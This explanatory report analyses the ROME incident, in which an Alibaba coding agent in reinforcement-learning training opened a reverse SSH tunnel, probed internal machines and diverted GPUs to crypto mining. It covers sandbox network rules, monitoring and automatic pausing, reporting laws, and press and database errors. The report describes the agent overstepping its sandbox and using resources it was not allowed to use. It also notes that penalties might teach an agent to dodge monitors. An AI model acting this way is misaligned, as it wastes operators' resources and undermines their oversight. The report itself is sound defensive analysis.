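An agent that repairs a date function does not need to contact the company's other servers, so the simplest protection against probing is to give it no route to them. Alibaba Cloud's *Agent Sandbox network planning and scaling* advises customers to treat every sandbox as untrusted and put sandboxes on their own network. To prevent internal probing, it also recommends blocking connections to private addresses, which organisations use for their internal machines. The guide is undated and does not mention ROME, so the team may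 not have had it at the time.

Separate credentials limit the damage if the agent reaches another machine anyway. Cloud servers usually have a metadata service, an internal address where programs can fetch the server's settings and often temporary access keys. Alibaba Cloud advises blocking sandboxes from reaching it. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, its agent-testing software, Hawk, blocks the equivalent service on Amazon's cloud. Hawk also keeps the keys for calling the model out of the sandbox. A trusted program outside the sandbox calls the model and passes in only the resulting commands.

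Even the strictest sandbox would need a route to the ROCK proxy that forwards the agent's requests to the model, but one known route is much easier to monitor than an open network.

Running separate networks at this scale takes work. Alibaba Cloud allows at most 65,536 network interfaces in one security group, a set of machines that share network rules, and recommends no more than about 52,000. ROCK can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, which could nearly fill a group. Downloads from a new subnet also time out until an engineer adds a route to the internet. Some tasks need several machines that talk to each other, such as a web server and a database. METR lets machines within a task communicate and blocks traffic between tasks, but a task that involves scanning a network for open ports cannot use some of METR's strictest settings.

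### Closing the way out

Blocking private addresses doesn't stop connections to the internet. The last of Alibaba Cloud's suggested outgoing rules allows traffic to every public address, with a note to open it as needed. A team that copied the whole list would have stopped the probing but not the tunnel or the miner's connection to its pool. By contrast, a METR sandbox can by default reach only the DNS service and the other parts of its own task.

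A proxy that allows only web traffic falls between these two. Docker's *Network policies* describes one for sandboxes on a developer's own computer. It blocks connections that use other protocols, including SSH and those usually used for mining. The table shows how each kind of rule would probably have affected the acts the Alibaba team reported, assuming the rule worked.

| Sandbox's network access | Internal probing | Reverse SSH tunnel | Connection to a mining pool | Installing a package |
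|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Possible | Possible | Possible | Works |
| Internet only, private addresses blocked | Blocked | Possible | Possible | Works |
| Web traffic only, private addresses blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked in its usual form | Works |
| Named package sites only, through a proxy | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Works from those sites |
| None | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Only if the sandbox already has a copy |

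The last column shows the main drawback. Software projects depend on other people's packages, and an agent that cannot install a missing one may fail a task it could otherwise solve. This would also distort RL training, because the agent would get a low score due to a network rule rather than its code.

Developers can avoid most of this by downloading what the agent needs before it starts. In an example from the cloud company Vercel, the sandbox first fetches its input data. The developer then blocks all network access except to the model, runs the agent, briefly allows access to one storage address to deliver the results, and then shuts off the network completely.

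The Alibaba team was well placed to do something similar. Each of its tasks came with a recipe for the software environment, so the packages could go into the stored image from which the sandbox started. When the team chose its roughly 2,000 RL tasks, it dropped those with unstable environments, such as tasks that relied on outside services that might limit or block its requests. It did this to make the scores reliable, but it also means that few of the remaining tasks can have needed the open internet, so blocking access during RL would probably have caused little disruption. The agents that built the tasks would have been harder to restrict, because they had to work out which packages a project needed and try them.

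A company can also keep its own copies of outside software. Gao and colleagues describe an internal store of sandbox images at Alibaba, which they set up for reliability, not security. Before they set it up, long sandbox startup failures had affected seven of 60 training iterations. Afterwards, more than 99.99 percent of sandboxes started successfully. A package store could likewise make training more reliable, and it would remove the need for outside access.

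Such a store must not itself become a way out, as the shared package service did for OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident. METR's proxy lets a sandbox download from a named site but, with few exceptions, not upload to it, so an agent can copy a project from GitHub but cannot send changes back. METR acknowledges that some data can still get out, because the web address in a download request can carry it.

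These network rules apply whatever the reason for a connection. The sandbox would have blocked the connection even if a poisoned package had started the miner or a planted instruction had led the agent to open the tunnel. The team could therefore have protected its servers without first settling questions about the agent's motives.

### Keeping GPUs out of reach

Network rules would probably have stopped the miner from earning anything, but a program can waste GPU time without a connection. Running tasks on machines without GPUs prevents this directly, and Gao and colleagues do so by default. Alimama Tech's *How Alibaba’s ROCK & ROLL Enable Scalable Agentic AI Training*, a machine-made summary of a company blog post, describes the same arrangement for ROCK and gives low cost as the reason. It is a weak source, and the post may describe a later set-up. If ROME's sandboxes ran this way, the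 GPU mining is even harder to explain.

If some sandboxes shared servers with GPUs, a simple configuration error could explain how the agent got access to one. On some servers, the software that runs containers (the usual form of sandbox) gives a container every GPU if a setting in its stored image requests them, unless the operator has turned this off. Many machine-learning images include that setting, so the agent would have found a GPU in its sandbox without having to break into anything. The system that Gao and colleagues describe moves work to other compatible hardware when the preferred hardware is unavailable, so engineers also have to check that a ban on GPUs holds there.

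Some tasks, such as training a small model, need a GPU. Machine learning is one of the eight fields in the team's benchmark, and leaving these tasks out of training will produce an agent that is worse at them. The tasks can run on a few separate machines that have GPUs but no internet access. Giving a machine both is riskier. In METR's system, a sandbox with a GPU and full internet access connects without the usual proxy, so METR has no proxy record of what the sandbox contacted.

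### Noticing sooner and stopping automatically

Preventive rules sometimes fail, so developers also need to monitor the resources each sandbox uses. ROCK can already report this for any running sandbox. Deciding how much is too much is harder, because agent tasks vary enormously and a fixed limit would stop many legitimate attempts. In a large training run at Alibaba, Gao and colleagues found that the longest attempts took more than 40 times the average number of steps.

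RL offers a better comparison because the agent attempts the same task many times. Suppose fifteen of sixteen attempts at the date task use between two and four minutes of processor time and the sixteenth uses two hours. The sixteenth may be a legitimate attempt that got stuck in a loop, but someone should look at it. Comparing attempts fails if every attempt includes the miner, as might happen with an infected image. In that case, comparing the task with others of the same kind helps.

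Engineers can look for unauthorized mining by comparing GPU activity with the training schedule. In the run that Gao and colleagues describe, the GPUs reserved for training sat idle for up to 62 percent of an iteration, waiting for the agent to finish enough attempts. A miner that used only this idle time would hardly slow the training, but it would be easy to detect because the GPUs would be busy when no work was scheduled.

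Alerts would be more useful if they identified the training episode, which the firewall's alerts could not do. If each sandbox has its own proxy, the connection record immediately shows which sandbox was responsible, but this uses more memory and processing power. In one of METR's strict configurations, a sandbox that reaches named sites without its own network card needs 128 megabytes more memory than one with a card, and up to one more virtual processor. For 10,000 sandboxes, that adds about 1,250 gigabytes of memory and up to 10,000 virtual processors.

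Once an alert identifies a sandbox, software can pause it without waiting for an engineer. ROME's violations recurred across several runs before the team found the cause, and automatic pausing could have cut most of them short. Pausing is still useful after engineers tighten the rules because, according to Alibaba Cloud, a running sandbox keeps its old network settings until someone recreates it.

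The more false alarms there are, the more review work pausing creates. If the system runs 100,000 episodes a day and wrongly pauses one in a thousand, someone has to review 100 episodes every day. The pauses would hardly affect training. Gao and colleagues start more attempts than they need, so that a few slow or failed ones do not hold up the rest. The ROME team already discarded attempts spoiled by technical faults and started new ones. The team would need to save a suspicious sandbox before discarding it, which ROCK can do by storing the sandbox's current state as a new image. Investigators could then search that image for a poisoned package or a planted instruction.

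It is less clear how a paused episode should count in training. The agent learns nothing from its mistake if the episode gets no score, but a penalty may teach it to avoid the alarm instead of the behaviour, much as the model in Google's accidental experiment learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts. It seems safer to keep at least some of the monitoring out of the score, so that developers can still trust it as a measurement.

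Software can also check commands before they run. The team's agent framework, iFlow CLI, can warn about destructive commands or intercept them. Such a check might recognise a command that opens a tunnel, but it would miss a miner hidden in a package's installation script, because the agent's command would only install the package. Command checks are therefore useful, but network rules are still needed.

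### What the team did afterwards

*Let It Flow* describes a response aimed at the model rather than the sandbox. The team designed new training data around its three categories of unsafe behaviour. *Safety and security* means that an agent does not take harmful actions on its own or give in to malicious instructions. *Controllability* means that it stays within the limits people set, even during long tasks, and does nothing irreversible without permission. *Trustworthiness* means that people can follow and check what it did, and that it does not invent facts or deceive them.

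ROME's tunnel could belong to either of the first two categories, because it was a hazardous action that nobody had asked for and it also crossed a boundary. This overlap matters little when the categories are used to produce examples, but it would make counts by category hard to interpret.

The team then collected, bought and wrote examples of security problems. It also built a red-teaming system, which simulates an attacker to find weaknesses, and used it to hide these problems in harmless tasks. One of the problems was the shortcut through protected system files.

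For each kind of task, the team produced what it calls golden trajectories, complete solutions that avoid the danger, for use in later fine-tuning and RL. In fine-tuning, the model simply learns to imitate these solutions, but their use in RL is less clear. ROME's published reward depends on unit tests, so an agent that changes a protected file and passes the tests would still get the full reward unless a test checks that file. The team does not say whether it added such tests.

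The team also does not report whether any of this worked. Its benchmarks measure how well ROME uses tools, searches for information and completes programming tasks. Experts also compared results on 100 real user requests, judging function, appearance, code quality, page structure and understanding of the request, but not safety. The firewall was already recording violations, so the easiest test would have been to count them per 100,000 episodes before and after the new training, with the network rules unchanged.

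Axios reported that the researchers "added tighter restrictions for the model" and improved its training. The team's account supports the claim about training, but it describes no change to ROCK, the network rules or access to GPUs, so it doesn't support the claim about restrictions unless Axios meant the safety examples. Axios probably didn't get the information elsewhere, since it also reported that neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately replied to its questions. The team may well have tightened its sandboxes, but there is no public record that it did.

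If safety training was the only response, it was not enough. A model that has learned to avoid tunnels may still open one occasionally, and training does not stop a cryptocurrency miner that arrives in a software package. Network rules would have guarded against both. The training is more valuable for the finished product, because customers may run ROME on computers where Alibaba does not control the network.

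### Whether anyone had to report it

The new American laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would not have required the team to report the incident, mainly because ROME is too small. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after the team posted its report, and the RAISE Act takes effect a year later.

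A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. ROME has about 3 billion active parameters, and the team trained it on about 800 billion tokens before fine-tuning:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²².

RL adds little computation. If the team made 200 updates with 500 attempts each, and each attempt ran to 50,000 tokens, the agent would have produced 5 billion tokens. At eight operations per parameter per token, which includes generating the tokens, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1 percent of the first figure.

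California's law also counts the computation used to train the base model, which is much larger. Alibaba's Qwen team says it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. By the same formula, this adds about 6.5 × 10²³ operations and brings the total to roughly 6.6 × 10²³. The law's threshold is about 150 times as high, so the total would still fall below it even if this estimate were ten times too low.

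The answer could differ if a teacher model was the agent. Qwen3-Coder-480B has 35 billion active parameters, so training it on even 36 trillion tokens would take about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. Claude may be above the threshold, but Anthropic does not publish its training compute. California places the duty to report on the model's developer, so if Claude was the agent, any duty would fall on Anthropic, while Alibaba would have had the logs.

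California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours. Under California's definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lost GPU time and an unexplained tunnel would probably not qualify, even for a much larger model.

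A threshold based on computing power makes sense for laws about catastrophes, since the most capable models generally take the most computing power to train. But it is a poor way to predict which agents will misuse a server, because opening a tunnel or starting a miner takes little skill. A threshold low enough to cover ROME would also cover a great many other small models, most of them harmless. A duty to report certain events, whatever the size of the model, would suit this kind of incident better.

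China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 came out in September 2026. According to InternetUA, whose account comes from Reuters by way of another Ukrainian outlet, it requires blocking abnormal behaviour by agents, such as gaining access without permission, deceiving evaluators and exploiting weaknesses in isolated environments. These examples concern what an agent does, not how large it is, and the first could cover ROME's probing and perhaps its tunnel.

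"Requires" may be too strong, because the earlier versions of the framework were guidance, not binding law. InternetUA mentions no duty to report such behaviour to the authorities or the public. It reports that Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi are setting up internal teams to assess catastrophic risks, and that experts consider safety testing in China well behind the voluntary testing by American developers.

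## How the press reported it

Nearly everything in the news stories that followed Alexander Long's post on X comes from two paragraphs that the Alibaba team published, though no law required it to. None of the outlets discussed here reported an interview with the researchers or obtained the logs. The coverage is therefore fairly easy to check, because any detail the team did not publish needs another source, and the outlets don't name one.

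### From a screenshot to the news

Long posted the screenshot on Friday 6 March 2026. According to *Alibaba's AI Agent Mined Crypto Without Permission*, Ryan Adams, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency media company Bankless, picked it up within hours. The story therefore reached people interested in cryptocurrency almost as soon as those interested in AI.

Axios published its story on Saturday. The Block, which covers the cryptocurrency business, followed on Sunday afternoon and credited Long. On Monday morning Semafor ran a three-paragraph item that quoted Axios. By then smaller cryptocurrency sites had published their own versions, including *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* (Oramas, 2026). The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted another, *Alibaba's AI Agent Autonomously Launched Crypto Mining Operation During Training Sessions*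 (2026).

Technology and science sites also covered the incident, including heise, Live Science and Tom's Hardware. The Tom's Hardware headline was *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*. The security trade press treated the incident as a warning to companies. SC Media published *The ROME Incident*, a column by Shira Shamban, a vice president at the security company CYE.

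Some of these stories borrowed from each other, as their wording sometimes shows. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided more computing resources and "financial capacity" would help it complete its tasks. A day later, Oramas wrote that ROME had apparently determined that additional compute and "financial capacity" would help. The team never used that odd phrase, so Oramas very probably took the claim from The Block or from someone who had copied it. Readers who saw the same motive on both sites might have thought two reporters had confirmed it.

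### The claims compared with the team's account

The table sets the most common claims beside what the team wrote in *Let It Flow*.

| Claim | Who made it | What the team wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The paper was new | Axios | It had posted the paper nine weeks earlier |
| The agent freed itself or broke out | Axios, Live Science | The agent acted outside the "intended sandbox". The team described no barrier that it broke |
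| The agent mined secretly | Axios, heise | The mining was "quietly diverting compute". The team did not report that the agent hid it |
| The agent decided that money or computing power would help | The Block, Oramas, SC Media | The events were "instrumental side effects". The team gave no motive |
| The agent was stopped | Semafor | The firewall flagged violations, which kept recurring. The team did not explain how they ended |
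| The team tightened restrictions | Axios, Live Science | It made safety examples for training. It described no new limits on the sandbox |

Calling the paper new was a small and understandable mistake, because Long's post had only just drawn attention to it. Most of the other claims are guesses that a reader of the passage could easily make. An agent that opens a tunnel to an outside machine has, in a loose sense, escaped, and a company that finds a mining program on its servers will presumably remove it and tighten its rules. But the reporters presented these guesses as part of the team's account, and readers could discover this only by opening the paper.

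Press reports stated the claim about motive with more certainty as it spread. The Block used it to explain the team's phrase "instrumental side effects" and qualified it with "apparently". Oramas kept the "apparently" but put the claim in a sentence that begins "Researchers confirmed", although the researchers had supposedly confirmed only that nobody had programmed the behaviour. In SC Media, Shamban dropped "apparently" and wrote that the agent had "autonomously decided" it needed more compute and more capital. None of the three supported the claim with a log or a statement from the team. The claim may not have started with The Block, since the much-discussed LessWrong post had already made nearly the same one.

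The reporters also differed, sometimes within one article, on whether the agent had mined or only tried to. The Block described the agent as hijacking GPUs in its headline but as attempting to mine in its opening sentence. Axios wrote in its headline that the agent "started secretly mining" and further down that the team had discovered it "attempting" to mine. The cautious wording understates what the team claimed, but it was reasonable because no logs had been published.

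### Details from nowhere

A few accounts went much further than these paraphrases. Shamban dated the alerts to between 3 and 7 March 2026, which is impossible because the team had published its account by January. Those dates closely match the week the story became popular, so someone probably mistook the date of the news for the date of the event.

In the same column, Shamban writes that the agent got into cloud billing accounts and corporate digital wallets, authorised payments for better computing services, and disguised its mining program under the name "sys_update". The team reported none of this. Shamban gives no source for the disguise, which, if real, would be the best available evidence that the agent meant to deceive someone.

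Shamban also valued the diverted computing power in the tens of thousands of dollars. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, even $20,000 would pay for 10,000 GPU-hours, which is more than eighty GPUs mining continuously for all five days of the supposed incident. A large training cluster has that many, but the team didn't report how many GPUs were used or for how long, so the cost can't be calculated.

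The impossible dates in the column make it hard to believe that the security executive had private information. The column contains other slips, such as a reference to the "trillions" of weights in a neural network just after it describes a model with 30 billion.

The claim about billing accounts also appears in *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels*, a blog post by grith, a company that was about to launch a security product for coding agents. The post says the agent opened several tunnels, while the team described one. It is unclear whether the post or the column copied the other, or both used a third source. Both companies sell protection against this kind of threat, so they have a commercial reason to describe it vividly, but that doesn't show that either invented anything.

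da Costa, in *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Hijacks Cloud GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining*, wrote that ROME's backdoors bypassed Alibaba's security infrastructure "completely". Yet the incident came to light only because Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised the alarm.

Other mistakes look like ordinary misreadings. Live Science reported that the behaviour "wasn't seen in the training stage", but the team had written only that its first sign of the behaviour did not come from *training curves*. Live Science later calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, so the article gives two incompatible accounts of when it happened.

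Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that the agent had breached "safety, controllability, and trustworthiness barriers". Those were the three categories into which the team later sorted unsafe behaviour, not the names of barriers. The site also described the researchers as impressed by ROME's resourcefulness. The team wrote that it was impressed by "the capabilities of agentic LLMs", then complained about their safety in the same sentence. This was a polite remark about the whole field and had nothing to do with mining.

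### Who added caution

Live Science used the strongest escape language of the larger outlets. Its headline said the agent "broke out", and its subheading was about AI wanting to "break free". Its reporter, Roland Moore-Colyer, usefully corrected the headline by writing that ROME did not go rogue or choose to mine through "conscious decision-making". But the team had not discussed consciousness, and an agent could follow a plan without being conscious, so his remark doesn't settle whether ROME had a plan.

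Moore-Colyer then gave a different motive, writing that the agent had mined to get a high score or reward. The team did not claim this either, and as far as anyone knows, mining did not improve ROME's score. Tom's Hardware gave a similar explanation, introducing it with "It is thought that" without saying who thought so. Moore-Colyer was more careful later in the Live Science article, calling the trigger unclear and suggesting that ROME's training data might have included material about mining. Almost no other reporter considered this mundane explanation, although it is one of the more plausible ones.

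Heise opened its story with an agent that "developed a mind of its own" but ended more calmly, saying that the software had no malicious intent and did what seemed useful during training. It also claimed, without support, that the researchers had ruled out prompt injection, which would have reassured readers about one of the main alternative explanations.

Tom's Hardware called the agent "crafty" and "sly", but its report was the most useful to a sceptical reader because it named the section of the paper and quoted the sentences on the tunnel and the mining in full. Readers could see from these quotations that the team had not described any decision by the agent to acquire money. The Block also quoted the sentence on mining at length and gave the paper's dates correctly, so a careful reader could have noticed that the "new" research was two months old.

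### Rogue machine, security failure or cryptocurrency story

All six of the better-known outlets (Axios, The Block, Semafor, heise, Tom's Hardware and Live Science) mentioned mining in their headlines, and none named the tunnel there. The team had given the tunnel more weight, calling it the "most striking instance". That emphasis makes sense for people who run servers, but general readers can understand a machine making money for itself without explanation, and few of them know what a reverse SSH tunnel is.

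Axios went furthest in presenting the agent as having plans of its own, writing that it "went rogue and started a side hustle". Da Costa put the same idea more crudely, writing that ROME had "learned to steal". Axios also concluded that agents going beyond their prompts "are no longer rare", but its examples are weak evidence for this. They include a lawsuit over a chatbot's conversations with a man who later killed himself, and a social network where agents chatted about their work. In neither did an agent leave its assigned task to do something else.

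The security writers offered practical advice. Shamban recommended that companies block SSH by default and set hard limits on computing resources. 99Bitcoins, a cryptocurrency site, told developers who rent GPUs to check their sandboxes and watch outgoing traffic for signs of mining. This advice is sensible whatever caused the incident, so the security articles can be useful even where their account of ROME is unreliable.

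Cryptocurrency sites mostly repeated The Block's facts but did not all draw the same lesson. One article reposted by MEXC began by calling the incident "fresh ammunition" for "AI fearmongers". It also credited Alibaba with revealing the behaviour, as if the company had announced it.

The press made little of ROME's Chinese origin that week. Semafor called ROME a "Chinese AI agent" in a headline that did not name Alibaba, and heise also introduced it as Chinese. Axios and The Block named Alibaba but did not mention China. None of the six blamed Chinese regulation or suggested that Chinese developers were unusually careless. That angle became prominent only in September, when Reuters included ROME in its investigation of agents running on Chinese models.

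### Requests for comment and missing updates

Axios asked the research team and Alibaba for comment, and The Block also tried to reach the paper's lead author, Weixun Wang. Neither outlet got an immediate reply. This is weak evidence that Alibaba was avoiding questions, because Axios published on a Saturday and The Block published on Sunday afternoon in New York, when it was 4:30 a.m. on Monday in Beijing. Neither article contains a later response. The other four outlets do not mention asking for comment.

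The FutureLab2025 post about a security audit, which may or may not have come from the developers, appeared about 17 hours before The Block's story and 31 hours before Semafor's. Neither story mentions it. The reporters may not have seen the post, or may reasonably have doubted its account. Still, one sentence about it, with a warning about the source, would have told readers that the motive was in dispute.

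None of the six outlets appears to have corrected its story or added the audit explanation afterwards. Axios published its short article before the post, so it would have had to update the article to include the explanation. News organisations seldom do that unless someone complains, and Alibaba does not seem to have complained.

### How the incident entered the databases

Researchers and officials often rely on incident databases to learn how frequently AI systems go wrong, and many of these databases draw on press stories. The OECD's monitor, which lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards, automatically processes articles from a news-collecting service called Event Registry. Checking each entry for five minutes would take one person nearly 1,500 hours, or most of a working year.

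The short AI-generated summary in the OECD entry on ROME is broadly accurate, except that it mentions several tunnels. A second AI-generated text below it is meant to explain why the monitor labels the event an incident, but it doesn't mention ROME, mining or Alibaba. It covers a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, agents that deleted emails, outages at Amazon's cloud service, AI toys that gave children explicit information, an FBI warning and deceptive behaviour by Claude.

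Part of this could have come from the Axios story, which mentions the lawsuit and Claude. But Axios wrote nothing about toys, deleted emails, the FBI or Amazon. The text refers throughout to "the article", so the software more likely worked from a round-up of AI news that included ROME, and produced an explanation of why the round-up as a whole described real harm.

The monitor classifies an event as an incident if harm has occurred and as a hazard if it might. The ROME page's explanation for choosing "incident" mistakenly relies on a death and several other harms that had nothing to do with ROME. The label may still be right, because lost GPU time is a real if modest economic harm and the entry's tags list economic harm to a business, but the explanation doesn't give this reason. The mistake was still uncorrected on 5 December 2026, almost nine months after the date on the entry. The page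 warns readers not to present its contents as the OECD's official views.

The AI Incident Database is a separate project to which anyone can submit reports. In *AI Incident Roundup*, its editor, Atherton (2026), lists the 109 entries it added from February to April, when all the early coverage of ROME appeared. None covers ROME, although one covers the agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer. ROME is also missing from the 148 entries Atherton lists for May to July.

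The database's stated purpose is to record harms and near harms from the *deployment* of AI, and ROME was still in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the July list includes two incidents that happened during tests: the break-in at Hugging Face and a case in which a Claude model posted details of a sandbox exploit on public websites. But an editor could reasonably treat those differently, because both affected the world outside the developer's own systems, which ROME is not known to have done.

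But the omission may not have been deliberate. Atherton explains that entries can appear long after the events and that clusters partly reflect what he happened to research. The July list, for example, includes the deletion of Summer Yue's emails, which had been in the news since February, and many entries from Kosovo, because he went looking for them.

Such gaps also affect other projects. The tracker described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so its trends leave out any case missing from that database. MIT did test its method, by comparing eight models with two expert reviewers. A similar comparison might have caught the OECD's explanation, which a person who knew the story would immediately reject.

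Two commercial databases attached news to the wrong organisation. CertiK, which rates the security of cryptocurrency projects, lists the news about the agent on its page for one called Rome. It filed one headline under security exploits and another under product launches. Rankiteo, which scores companies on cybersecurity, cut Alibaba's score from 771 to 758 over an incident in which an AI agent at Meta exposed personal data. Rankiteo's *Meta Agent AI starts going rogue to leak Employee and User data* mentions ROME only as an earlier example of unpredictable behaviour. The software presumably found Alibaba's name in the text and attributed the Meta incident to Alibaba.

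### The case for the alarmed coverage

The passage might have stayed unread without an alarming post like Long's, since nothing suggests that anyone else was about to share it. Nearly all the scrutiny came after Long's post, including the argument over teacher models, the doubts about poisoned packages and the FutureLab2025 post. If that last post was genuine, press attention got the developers to say more.

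The alarm in the press coverage came from the research team, which had called the behaviour hazardous, unauthorized and spontaneous, and had found it troubling that it happened outside the intended sandbox. The team ended its discussion by calling for "sustained community attention to this phenomenon". Reporting the incident without conveying the researchers' concern would have misrepresented them.

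This defence justifies the alarm better than it justifies the errors. Long's post was as excited as any of the headlines, but it showed readers the team's own words, and it made the story famous. The mistaken claims that the agent wanted money, emptied wallets and disguised a process came later and were not needed to attract attention. Reporters could have checked them against the passage, which takes about two minutes to read.

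The errors may also lead some developers to keep quiet about similar incidents, which would be hard to detect. The team could have left two paragraphs out of a long paper without anyone noticing. Other teams now know that the press could turn such an admission into a story about an AI that learned to steal. Some developers will publish anyway, and a few may give more detail to prevent this kind of guesswork.
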